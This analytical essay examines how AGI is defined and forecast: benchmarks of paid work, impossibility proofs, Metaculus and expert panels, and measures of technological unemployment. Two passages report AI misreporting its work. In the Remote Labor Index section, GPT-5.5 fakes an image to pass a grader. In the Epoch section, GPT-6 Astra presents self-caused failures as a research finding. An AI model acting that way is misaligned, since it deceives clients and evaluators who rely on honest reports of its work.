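These numbers are invented, and firms might move much faster. The system could also speed up scientific research, which would raise growth by more than the savings on wages would. But long delays are plausible. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, cite a study estimating that, for visual tasks computers could already do, employing people would still be cheaper for decades, even if the cost of automation halved every year.

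Todd points out that an AI could be brilliant at scientific research but unable to do most other jobs. If its discoveries made the economy grow by 10% a year, it would pass Nadella's test without meeting OpenAI's definition.

### When the definition contains the prediction

If AGI means AI that makes the world economy grow by 10% a year, "AGI will cause fast growth" is true by definition. The claim predicts nothing, because it would be true whether growth took off next year or stayed at 3% forever. In the second case, AGI would never have arrived. "AGI will cause mass unemployment" is also true by definition if a system counts as AGI only after it has put large numbers of people out of work.

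Circular definitions can also make people appear to disagree when they don't. Suppose two forecasters both think there is a 60% chance that AI will be able to do most paid work by 2035, and a 6% chance that it will have brought 10% growth by then. The first defines AGI by ability and the second by growth. If such growth could come only from AI able to do most paid work, their beliefs look like this:

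| | Chance of AGI by 2035 | Chance of 10% growth by 2035, given AGI | Overall chance of 10% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI defined by ability | 60% | 10% | 6% |
| AGI defined by growth | 6% | 100% | 6% |

In a debate, the first would sound confident about AGI and sceptical about growth, and the second would sound like the reverse, even though they disagree only about what "AGI" means.

OpenAI's definition can become partly circular too. If "outperform" means only that AI does better work, it's an open question whether employers will replace people with it. On Todd's reading, employers would already prefer the AI for almost any job, so the claim that AGI will replace workers predicts little beyond how quickly they act on that preference.

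Growth is still a reasonable thing to forecast. "Will world GDP grow by 10% in any year before 2040?" is a clear question that doesn't need the word AGI. The problem is using the same outcome as both the definition and the prediction. A definition by effects is also little use as an early warning. Todd likes "transformative AI" because it picks out what matters most, but he notes that we can't use it to tell which systems will turn out to be transformative.

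### How economists avoid the problem

Economists who study the effects of AGI usually define it by the work AI could do. Pascual Restrepo says AGI arrives when we know how to automate all work with a finite amount of computing power. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh similarly define it as AI that can perform every task humans can. Neither definition mentions growth or employment, so economists can use a model to work out what happens to output and wages. The answer depends on assumptions that could be wrong, such as how fast computing power grows.

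Thompson and colleagues, commenting on Restrepo's paper, give reasons why AGI might not lead to the predicted growth. Scarce inputs that neither labour nor computing can replace, such as rare earth minerals, could limit output. Computing power may grow more slowly as chips approach physical limits. A "finite" amount of computing can also be very large, so a task could count as feasible even if having AI do it costs thousands of times what a person would charge.

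Requiring AI to be able to do all work is also very strict. Thompson and colleagues give the example of professional athletes, whom people pay to watch partly because they are human. If no machine can replace them, AGI in Restrepo's sense might never exist, however capable AI becomes. Thompson and colleagues suggest requiring only that AI can do every task in some set with finite computing power, and that total output can grow without limit if the amount of work done on those tasks does. AGI could then exist even if athletes kept their jobs.

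The looser version solves the problem of athletes, but its second condition brings growth back into the definition. Growth need only be possible, since output might still stagnate if computing power stopped growing. Someone would also need a model of the whole economy to tell whether a given set of tasks was enough, so this version is hard to use in a bet.

In 2025, Thompson and colleagues also doubted that AI would soon master every kind of task. They cited ARC-AGI-2, where scores were still low even though the cost per puzzle had risen more than a thousandfold. AI has since solved most of those puzzles, but their point about cost still applies to any task that AI can do only at great expense.

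### Tests on paid work

Nobody can test an AI on all work, so researchers test it on a sample of tasks. OpenAI released one such test, GDPval, in September 2025. It covers 44 occupations in the nine sectors that contribute most to US GDP. Experienced professionals based the tasks, such as drafting a legal brief or a nursing care plan, on their own work. Other professionals compare the AI's result with a human expert's without knowing which is which.

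At launch, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 did at least as well as the expert on 47.6% of tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5 on 38.8% (results discussed on Justified Posteriors, a podcast on the economics of AI). By May 2026 the leading models had reached about 85%, according to the online publication Every (2026).

Human graders agreed with each other only about 70% of the time, so the score depends partly on taste. The score also barely reflects how bad the failures are. The podcast puts the rate of catastrophic errors at 2.7%, and one such error could cost an employer more than dozens of good reports are worth.

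GDPval's main limitation is that it gives the AI a clear assignment and the files it needs. Real workers often have to find out what needs doing, persuade colleagues and attend meetings. One Useful Thing's *Real AI Agents and Real Work* says that such a test measures tasks rather than whole jobs. A professor teaches, does research, advises students and writes annual reports, so an AI that writes the reports changes the job without replacing the professor.

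The Remote Labor Index uses larger pieces of work. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, developed it with the data company Scale AI. The Chinese outlet 新智元, in *AI打工大排行* (2026), reports that the index's 240 projects came from 358 freelancers on the platform Upwork and were worth over $144,000 in total, an average of about $600. The median project took a person 11.5 hours. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis.

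Human evaluators compare each AI result with the professional's and judge whether a paying client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. In July 2026, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported rates of 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These results don't cover newer models such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2.

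Fable 5's score corresponds to 38 of the 240 projects, so sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 11–20%. Some of the progress also came from a better setup, which gave agents up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional programs and a second agent that criticised drafts. Fable 5 had a budget of $150 per project, compared with $50 for the other two. Even $150 is much less than the average fee of $600, but a client would have to check every result to find the roughly one in six that was good enough.

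The Center for AI Safety also tried replacing the human evaluators with an AI judge. After calibration on older models, the judge scored GPT-5.5 at 17.9%, nearly three times the score from human evaluators. In one case, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a picture of a bathroom, while its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Catching this required opening the 3D model in the right software, which AI judges also find difficult. A forecasting question that uses the index should therefore require human grading.

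The index gives no credit for work that is useful but unfinished, and it leaves out jobs that depend on dealing with clients or a team, such as tutoring and project management. It also includes a lot of design and media work, so its mix of projects is very different from the mix of work in the economy as a whole.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies AI trends, tested models on its own staff's work. *How close is AI to taking my job?* describes an early version in February 2026, in which one researcher tried to get AI to do three of his regular tasks and it failed at all of them. By October the trial had grown to six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, *The Epoch Brief*). Staff graded the results by hand on the criteria they would apply to a colleague's work, so a score of 100% would mean Epoch could safely hand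 the task over.

*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra scored highest, with an average of 65%. But Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece of work if a person had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as a finding about the models it was testing.

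Epoch repeated the trial in November with newer models. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of the six models met the standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, and Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stick with their first attempts, and they preferred their own output to better work by people.

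"None on any task" makes AI look less capable than it is, because of how Epoch chooses the tasks. Hong and colleagues explain that Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from the October trial because Fable 5.1 could usually do it on the first attempt. Epoch now partly automates that step. If a test drops tasks once AI can do them, its pass rate can stay at zero while AI takes over more of the work. The trial also covers only one small organisation, whose staff judged how well AI could do their own jobs.

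| Test | Work sampled | What counts as success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPval | Self-contained tasks from 44 occupations | At least as good as an expert's work | About 85% (May 2026) |
| Remote Labor Index | 240 freelance projects | A client would accept it in place of the professional's | 15.8% (July 2026) |
| Epoch AI's trial | Tasks from one research organisation | Meets the full standard for employees | No task passed (November 2026) |

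The gap between 85% and 15.8% is too large for the choice of models to explain. Much of it probably comes from the size of the projects and the software they require. Small failures add up in a project with many parts. If each of ten parts independently had an 85% chance of being good enough, all ten would be good enough only about 20% of the time. Length alone doesn't explain the failures, though, because the Center for AI Safety found that agents did no worse on projects that took people longer.

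Neither GDPval nor the Remote Labor Index can settle whether AI already meets OpenAI's definition, because both leave out physical work and neither weights its tasks by their share of all pay. People who argue that AI meets the definition will cite GDPval, and their opponents will cite the Remote Labor Index. Work at a computer is only part of most jobs. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, considers Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI by a definition limited to intellectual tasks on a computer, but acknowledges that this definition excludes most actual jobs.

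## Turning "AGI is possible" into dated forecasts

People who agree on a definition of AGI can still mean three different things by "AGI is possible". They may mean that the laws of physics allow it, that researchers could build it with methods they already know, or that someone will probably build it by a certain date. Many people accept the claim about physics and reject the other two.

### Possible under the laws of physics

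The main argument that AGI is possible is that the human brain is a physical system and already has general intelligence. If one arrangement of matter can learn chess, law and carpentry, there is no obvious reason why an artificial one couldn't. The argument doesn't depend on knowing how the brain works. It also doesn't require the mind to be a computer program, since a machine could in principle copy whatever physical processes turn out to matter.

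To reject the argument, you would have to believe that thinking depends on something non-physical, or that only living things can have the physical properties thinking needs. Many people who doubt that AGI is coming believe neither. For example, *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science* (van Rooij, Guest and colleagues, 2024) argues that building AGI is infeasible but grants that human thought is a form of computation.

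The argument supports some definitions of AGI better than others. Brains show that a physical system can be as capable as a well-educated adult. But one of the definitions below requires outperforming leading professionals in every office job, and no brain does that. Meeting that definition would require combining the abilities of many people in one system. That may be easy for a machine, but the existence of brains doesn't prove it.

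The claim about physics has no deadline, so no number of failed projects could refute it. A new physical theory might count against it, but the theory would have to explain why brains are an exception. The claim is also of little use for planning, because someone who expects AGI in 2028 and someone who expects it in 2500 can both accept it.

### Reachable with known methods

The claim that known methods are enough is easier to test, provided that someone specifies the methods and the amount of computing power. For example:

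> Neural networks of the types in use in December 2026, trained with at most 1,000 times the computing power of today's largest models, can score 100% on Hendrycks and colleagues' test.

If companies used that much computing power and scores levelled off at 80%, that would be strong evidence against the claim, though its defenders could still blame the training data. If a new type of network reached 100% first, AGI would exist but this claim would remain unproven. The two sides would also need a judge to decide what counts as a new type.

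A mathematical proof could refute the claim that AGI is possible, and van Rooij and colleagues say they have one. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data on how people behave in different situations and can use any machine-learning method, present or future. Ingenia has to find a program, under a fixed length limit, that behaves roughly like a human.

The standard for "roughly" is very low. Let B be the set of all behaviours and B_s the set of behaviours that a person might show in situation s. The program A must satisfy:

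> Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s| / |B| + ε(n)

Here n measures how complex the situations are, and ε(n) is a margin that can shrink as n grows, but no faster than 1 divided by some fixed power of n. If 10 of 1,000 actions are ones a person might take, random guessing succeeds 1% of the time, and the program only has to beat 1% by that margin.

The proof works by reduction, showing that anyone who could solve Ingenia's problem could also solve another problem that is known to be hard. In that problem, you see sample inputs with yes-or-no answers and have to tell whether some short, efficient program predicts the answers perfectly or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. Computer scientists regard this as intractable, meaning roughly that the time needed grows too fast with the size of the problem for any computer to keep up. Van Rooij and colleagues conclude that Ingenia's problem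 is intractable too, and that a human-like system is astronomically unlikely within the next few decades.

*Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* (Guerzhoy, 2024) identifies a gap in the proof. The reduction works only if Ingenia's method can learn from any data that a computer could efficiently generate, but Ingenia only has to learn human behaviour, which is highly structured. People's chess moves, for instance, follow the rules of chess. Some data are unlearnable, such as the output of functions that cryptographers design to be impossible to reverse, but van Rooij and colleagues don't show that human behaviour is unlearnable too.

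If the proof worked, it would rule out things that computers already do. If we replace "human behaviour" with "the correct labels for the photographs in ImageNet", a well-known image collection, the same steps would show that computers can't learn to label those photographs. They would even show that computers can't learn to tell bright images from dark ones.

One could try to repair the proof by arguing that people can carry out any algorithm, so some human behaviour must be as hard to learn as the worst cases. Guerzhoy doubts this, because people have little working memory and usually need pen and paper for long calculations. If the data include what they write down, the learning problem may become much easier. A repaired proof would also have to account for learning methods that suit particular kinds of data, as certain networks suit images.

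Guerzhoy's objection seems decisive against the proof as it stands, but he doesn't claim to have shown that machine learning can produce AGI. Even if the proof were repaired, concluding "not for decades" would take further assumptions, because intractability describes how fast the difficulty grows. A repaired proof would also leave open whether AGI is intractable under the many definitions that only require a system to do tasks well, since Ingenia's goal is to imitate people.

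### Likely by a given date

A dated forecast is testable only if the event is defined. In October 2026 the investor Nathan Benaich published the *State of AI Report 2026* with nine predictions for the next 12 months, the last of which was "AGI 2027". Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Can the AGI 2027 prediction be graded?"), points out that the prediction doesn't define AGI. Benaich grades his own predictions strictly, checking every condition instead of just the easiest, and he scored the previous year's ten as two right, five partly right and three wrong. But "AGI 2027" has no conditions to check. By the loose definition that GPT-6 Astra already meets, AGI arrived before he made the prediction, while by the definition of Hendrycks and colleagues it may still not exist at the end of 2027.

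Even when terms are defined, small changes in wording can move a forecast by decades. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) describes the best-known example, an October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Another asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply. For both questions, respondents were told to consider feasibility, not adoption, and to ignore cases where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury.

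| | Every task | Every occupation |
|---|---|---|
| 50% chance, 2016 survey | 2061 | 2136 |
| 50% chance, 2022 survey | 2060 | 2164 |
| 50% chance, 2023 survey | 2047 | 2116 |
| 10% chance, 2023 survey | 2027 | 2037 |

An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so the forecast dates for automating all tasks and all occupations should be close. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it's hard to see which occupation would be left, so full automation of occupations should come no later than full automation of tasks. In the 2023 survey, however, the forecast date for occupations was 69 years later.

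Grace and colleagues don't know why the answers to the two questions differ. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before the question about occupations, respondents gave dates for automating the work of truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. The most common answers were in computing and mathematics, which include the respondents' own field. Thinking about specific jobs may have made full automation seem further off. Some people may also have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or have estimated when automation would be adopted, despite the instructions.

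The answer format also affected the forecasts. In the journal version of the paper, Grace and colleagues report that half of the respondents were given years and estimated the probability of a milestone by each, while the other half were given probabilities and estimated the year the milestone would reach each. For the question about tasks, the 50% point was 34 years away in the first format and 17 years away in the second. A journalist could therefore have used the same survey to report that AI would overtake humans in 2040, 2057 or 2116.

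Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and the forecast for all tasks moved 13 years earlier. Changing "task" to "occupation" in the question made over five times as much difference, so the researchers probably had no settled date in mind. The change between surveys is more informative than any of the dates, because the wording stayed the same.

### A Metaculus question, clause by clause

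In August 2020 Matthew Barnett opened a question on Metaculus with much more detailed criteria, *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* The prediction market Manifold has a copy of the rules. A single system must pass four tests:

1. It passes a two-hour Turing test, in which judges exchange text, images and audio with people and with the system, and ask difficult questions designed to expose the machine.
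2. With suitable robotic hardware and written instructions, it assembles a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4, or something equivalent.
3. It averages at least 90% on a large set of questions from many fields, compiled by Dan Hendrycks and others.
4. It solves at least 90% of the interview-level problems in a programming benchmark called APPS, with one answer per problem.

The system must also be "unified", so developers can't just combine four specialised programs. It should be able, for example, to explain its reasoning on the exam questions or report on its progress with the car.

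The question resolves as soon as someone demonstrates a system that passes all four tests, the developers of a system state confidently and credibly that it could pass, or Barnett and two AI experts of his choice decide by majority vote that a system qualifies.

In the second half of 2026, the median Metaculus forecast for the arrival of AGI was 8 November 2030. Forecasters gave a 25% chance that it would arrive before late March 2028 and a 25% chance that it would arrive after October 2036. The site's question about "weakly general" AI, which has easier tests, had a median of September 2027.

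The question could resolve yes without AGI. A system that is good at conversation, exams, short programs and model kits could pass all four tests and still be unable to manage a project for a month or remember what it learned last week, because no test lasts long enough to check for these abilities. The question could also resolve based on the claims of developers, who may have an interest in saying they have built AGI.

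AGI could also exist for years before the question resolved. An AI might do all computer work better than people while robots still struggled to handle the tiny parts of a model car. Judges might recognise it as an AI because it knew too much or answered too fast, or because its developers had trained it never to pose as a human. A company with a very profitable system might see no reason to pay for the tests.

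The rules have also changed. The original question required an average of 90% and at least 75% in every subject of the exam, but the February 2026 copy in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* shows only the 90% average. This makes the test slightly easier and makes old and new forecasts harder to compare.

The median of those forecasts moved from April 2030 in February 2025 to October 2033 that October, then to April 2033 in February 2026, and later back to 2030. *A visualization of changing AGI timelines 2023 2026* (2026) describes individual forecasters, including Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who also moved their dates later in 2025 and earlier in 2026. This makes it more likely that the median moved because people changed their minds, rather than simply because different people took part.

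### Reading a definition "in spirit"

Samotsvety, a group of experienced forecasters, instead dealt with such problems by telling its members to interpret its definition of AGI "in spirit" rather than literally. The definition was based on an adversarial Turing test, and the group knew it was imperfect. A system that did everyone's job but failed the test because it was too fast would presumably count.

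Judging a forecast by the spirit of the question is a sensible way to find out what a small group thinks about AGI, because members don't waste time on side requirements such as assembling a model car. But nobody can score the forecast if members disagree about what the spirit is, for example about whether AGI has to be able to do physical work. Literal rules are safer for a bet between people who don't trust each other, even though they sometimes produce a silly result.

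Barnett has also written a question that avoids both problems by not mentioning AI: in what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of its level in every earlier year? The answer would be easy to check, and it would reveal a transformation of the economy even if AI took over and conventional GDP collapsed. But energy use could stay below the threshold for years after AI became able to do most jobs.

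### The June 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute leaves the verdict to its Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, industry leaders and others, along with a group of superforecasters. Most of the superforecasters were in the top 2% for accuracy in a tournament run by a US intelligence research agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

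The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports on a survey from April and May. It defines AGI as a commercially available system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, can outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. The system is compared with human performance in 2025, and running it must cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labour.

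The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most LEAP panellists would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expects it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The median superforecaster expects it in 2047.

Combining the two answers gives a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 (0.8 × 0.5) and 60% by 2065. The chance would pass 50% in about 2057, so "experts expect AGI by 2050" would misreport the result. These figures are approximate, because medians from two questions don't necessarily combine into any one person's view.

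A majority vote avoids the need for a test such as assembling a model Ferrari, but panellists are then predicting each other's opinions. In 2025 the institute reworded part of an earlier report after critics complained that it had presented answers of this kind as ordinary probabilities. LEAP is a three-year project, so it's also unclear who would vote in 2050. A footnote in the June report describes the milestone differently, as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and a system could outperform 90% of lawyers without outperforming the best one.

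The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the panel's next survey, which ran from May to June and was about risks. The AGI dates therefore predate several of the year's most surprising results.

### How far to trust the dates

Nobody can score a forecast for 2050 yet, but we can check how the same kinds of forecasters did on nearer questions. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, did this for the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI progress the most, and AI researchers also underestimated it. The leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic.

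Todd, a member of the LEAP panel, forecast in August 2025 that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a very hard mathematics benchmark, by the end of 2026. That was higher than most panellists expected, but AI reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, was about 2054. OpenAI published an AI solution to a Millennium Prize problem in September 2026.

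This is a good reason to suspect the panel's date for AGI is too late. But the misses were mostly on mathematics and programming, and the panel's definition covers every non-physical occupation, including ones where success is much harder to measure. Most forecasters also correctly expected little effect on GDP and employment by now.

Some of the disagreement about dates has little to do with definitions. In January 2026, in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra proposed a much more demanding milestone, a "self-sufficient AI population". If every human suddenly died, these AIs and their robots could keep the power on, mine materials, make chips and produce more copies of themselves indefinitely. Cotra thinks such a population is more likely than not to exist within ten years.

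AI that could do all that would probably meet most of the LEAP definition too, but the median expert's answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, so Cotra and the typical panellist seem to have a real disagreement. A direct test would be hard, since nobody can remove all the humans to see what happens. Cotra also expects an ambiguous period in which AI does most of the work and nobody is sure whether the few remaining people are essential.

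## Measuring technological unemployment

The economist John Maynard Keynes gave technological unemployment its name in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He meant unemployment that arises because people find ways to save labour faster than they find new uses for it. He called this "only a temporary phase of maladjustment". He thought living standards in advanced countries would be four to eight times as high a century later, and that people might share the remaining work in 15-hour weeks.

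No statistical agency measures either of the two speeds in Keynes's definition, so a test has to look at their consequences. People who warn about technological unemployment today may have any of four consequences in mind:

| Claim | What to measure |
|---|---|
| AI displaces people from particular jobs | Employment, hiring and layoffs by occupation |
| Unemployment rises for a time | Unemployment rate and how long people stay unemployed |
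| Employment falls for good | Share of adults with a job, over many years |
| Workers earn less | Pay for the same kind of work, after inflation; labour share |

AI can displace many workers without causing persistent mass unemployment, and the labour economist Guy Berger is fairly confident that this will happen. *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026* (Berger, 2026) defines persistent mass unemployment as unemployment at least as bad as in 2009–13 that lasts longer. The US unemployment rate averaged about 8.7% in those five years, so one possible forecasting question is whether it will average at least 8.7% over any six-year period.

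Even displacement is harder to predict than it looks. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five or perhaps ten years. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Hasn’t AI Broken the Job Market Yet?* (2026) reports that US regulators have cleared more than 500 AI products for medical imaging, yet radiologists are in higher demand than before. Besides reading scans, radiologists compare them with the patient's history, decide how urgent the case is and explain the result.

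Pay needs to be measured separately from employment because people who lose good jobs may quickly take worse ones. In economic models, automation can raise or lower wages, and average pay can be misleading. Suppose a firm has two junior workers earning $20 an hour and eight senior workers earning $40, for an average of $36. If the firm stops employing junior workers, average pay rises to $40 even though nobody has had a raise.

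### What ten million lost jobs would do

Karger and colleagues report that experts expect the US to lose around 10 million jobs to AI by 2050 if AI progress is rapid. How this would affect the unemployment rate depends mostly on what those workers do next.

A country with 270 million adults, 62% participation and 4.5% unemployment has a labour force of 167.4 million people, of whom 159.9 million have jobs and 7.5 million are looking for one. If 10 million jobs disappear and are not replaced, and everyone affected looks for work, the unemployment rate rises to 10.5% (17.5 ÷ 167.4). If none of them look for work, the labour force shrinks to 157.4 million and the rate is 4.8% (7.5 ÷ 157.4).

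| | Before | All look for work | Half look for work | None look for work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unemployment rate | 4.5% | 10.5% | 7.7% | 4.8% |
| Participation rate | 62.0% | 62.0% | 60.1% | 58.3% |
| Share of adults with a job | 59.2% | 55.5% | 55.5% | 55.5% |

The same loss of jobs could therefore look like a severe recession or like an ordinary year. Only the share of adults with a job is the same in all three cases, which makes it the best measure of a lasting fall in employment. The share also falls as a population ages, so it's better to measure it among people aged 25–54, most of whom are too old to be students and too young to have retired.

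Something similar happened on a smaller scale in the past year. According to BLS, the US unemployment rate fell from 4.5% in November 2025 to 4.0% in November 2026. But the number of people with jobs also fell, by about 120,000, while the adult population grew by 1.2 million. The rate fell because 900,000 fewer people were looking for work. If participation had stayed the same and no more people had found jobs, the rate would have been about 5%.

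The fall in participation doesn't show that AI is driving people out of the labour force. Participation has barely changed since January, so most of the fall came around the turn of the year, when BLS usually updates its population estimates. Retirement also lowers participation. Only 328,000 people said they had stopped looking because they believed there were no jobs for them. In all, 5.5 million people wanted a job but didn't count as unemployed, and including them would raise the unemployment rate to 7.0%. That broader rate is useful in a test because it includes people who want work but have stopped looking.

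None of these measures would detect Keynes's 15-hour week, since everyone working it would count as employed. To test whether AI is reducing the total amount of work, you also need data on hours worked.

A reasonable minimum is to track the unemployment rate, the employed share of people aged 25–54, and pay for the same kind of work. Keynes's temporary maladjustment is a good description if only the unemployment rate gets worse and then recovers, but not if the employed share stays low for a decade.

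### Amodei's warning as a forecasting question

In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025), Dario Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Axios published the interview on 28 May 2025, so the forecast period runs from May 2026 to May 2030. He has repeated the warning since, including in a January 2026 essay that Fortune (2026) describes. If each repetition reset the deadline, the warning could never be proved wrong, so a fair test should keep the original dates.

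The part about unemployment could become this question:

> Will the seasonally adjusted US unemployment rate, as first published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, average at least 10.0% over any three consecutive months from June 2026 to May 2030? If BLS publishes no rate for a month, the next month with a published rate takes its place.

The question uses the rate "as first published" because BLS revises its figures. BLS originally put the rate for November 2025 at 4.6% and now puts it at 4.5%. Averaging over three months makes the test stricter than using a single month. The rate reached 10.0% in October 2009 but never averaged that much over three months during that recession. The question has no upper limit because unemployment of 25% would be even worse than Amodei warned.

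The latest unemployment rate is 4.0%, far below the 10% threshold. With today's labour force, reaching 10% would take another 10.2 million unemployed people, or an average increase of about 240,000 a month until May 2030. If half of those who lost their jobs stopped looking for work, it would take the loss of 18.5 million jobs. The period began only six months ago, so the current figures are evidence against a very early rise in unemployment, but not against the warning as a whole.

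The question could also resolve yes for reasons unrelated to AI, such as a banking crisis. Since the monthly series began in 1948, the three-month average has reached 10% twice, in 1982–83 and 2020. At that rate, the chance of another such episode within the next three and a half years is about 9%. Two episodes are a very small sample, but 9% is a useful starting point for someone who thinks AI will have no effect.

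Suppose another forecaster thinks AI doubles this chance to 18%. If unemployment then reaches 10%, that is fairly weak evidence about AI, because this forecaster thought it only twice as likely as the sceptic did.

Adding a condition about growth would make the test more informative. Amodei described to Axios a possible future in which the economy grows by 10% a year and "20% of people don't have jobs". (He presumably meant 20% of the labour force, because about 41% of American adults already don't have jobs.) Output usually falls in a recession, so high unemployment would be stronger evidence of technological unemployment if the economy were growing. But unemployment recovers later than output. US unemployment was still above 10% in the spring of 1983, months after the recession had ended. Requiring growth of at least 5% over the previous year would exclude that case, but it would also exclude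 a future in which AI displaces millions of people without making the economy grow fast.

It's better to include recessions when measuring technological unemployment, and to check separately whether the workers most exposed to AI did worse than others. AI could cause a recession, for instance if people who lost their jobs to it cut their spending, or most of the job losses it causes could happen during one.

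### Separating AI from other causes

The simplest way to find out whether someone lost a job because of AI is to ask employers or workers. The Miami Herald cites a count by the outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas in which US employers gave AI as the reason for nearly 55,000 layoffs in 2025, or about 0.03% of all workers. SmarterArticles' *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (2026) describes a survey of 1,250 US workers that the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon commissioned in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job because of AI since 2023, and about 6% said they had found a job that didn't exist before AI.

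If the survey is representative, 3% is about 5 million people, roughly 90 times the number in the employers' count. The survey covers a longer period, but that can't explain most of the gap. Employers may not disclose AI's role in layoffs, or may blame it for layoffs they had planned anyway, and workers often don't know why they lost their jobs. Both methods also miss people who never got a job because a firm decided not to hire.

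Most researchers compare groups of workers, starting with an exposure score for each occupation. One widely used set, by Eloundou and colleagues, estimates how many of an occupation's tasks a large language model could help with or take over. Other scores use records of what people ask AI to do. High exposure doesn't necessarily mean that jobs will disappear, since a tool that makes accountants more productive could lead firms to hire more of them or fewer.

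Researchers then compare changes over time, a method called difference-in-differences:

> Estimated effect = change for exposed workers − change for unexposed workers

If employment falls by 4% among exposed workers and grows by 3% among the others, the estimate is −7 percentage points. This is the effect of AI only if employment in both groups would otherwise have changed at the same rate. Programmers and roofers differ in many ways besides their exposure to AI, including how much interest rates and remote work affect them.

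Data on adoption allow a closer comparison between people in the same occupation at firms that use AI and at firms that don't. Anything that affects the whole occupation then cancels out. But firms choose whether to adopt AI, and those that do may already have been growing faster.

### Young workers in US payroll data

The best-known study of exposure to AI is *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* by the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026). It uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for over 26 million US workers. The study follows a fixed set of firms, which together have 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, from January 2021 to June 2026, and sorts occupations into five groups by exposure.

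Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22–25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment of young workers in the exposed jobs had also grown by 10%, it would have reached 1.10 times its 2022 level instead of falling to 0.89, so the shortfall is about 19% (1 − 0.89/1.10). Older workers had no comparable gap.

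The 13% fall mentioned earlier comes from the first version of the study, from August 2025. That estimate used a different method, which adjusts for conditions at each firm, so comparing it with the 19% figure exaggerates how much the shortfall has grown. By the simpler measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025 and 19% in June 2026.

The gap in young workers' employment comes from weaker hiring. Firms in the sample did not lay off exposed young workers at a higher rate, and departures fell at least as much in the most exposed jobs as in the least exposed. Young workers' employment fell mainly in occupations where people mostly use AI to do tasks for them, and did not fall in the same way where people mostly use it to help with their own work. Trends in base pay differed little between more and less exposed jobs.

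Several other explanations could account for part of the gap:

- **Interest rates** rose sharply in 2022, but adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to them leaves the estimate almost unchanged.
- **Education** matters much more. Comparing the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, young workers' employment fell by about 18 percentage points more in the most exposed. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves this to 9 points, which is only marginally significant.
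- **The pandemic** gave exposed occupations a boom that later faded. Their relative position has fallen about 30 points since mid-2020, and 13 of those points only brought it back to its pre-pandemic level.

It isn't obvious whether to adjust for education. If degrees matter because AI is good at what universities teach, adjusting removes part of AI's real effect. But if the pandemic damaged students' education, the unadjusted estimate may include the effect of that damage as well as AI's. Brynjolfsson and colleagues treat the estimates with and without the adjustment as a range and say that they haven't shown AI to be the cause.

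The gap is also much smaller in a national survey. In the ADP data, employment of young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 13.2 points relative to the least exposed between 2022 and 2024. The American Community Survey shows a difference of only 2.2 points, with a confidence interval that includes zero. ADP's clients are larger than the typical US firm, and the ADP sample excludes firms that opened or closed during the period.

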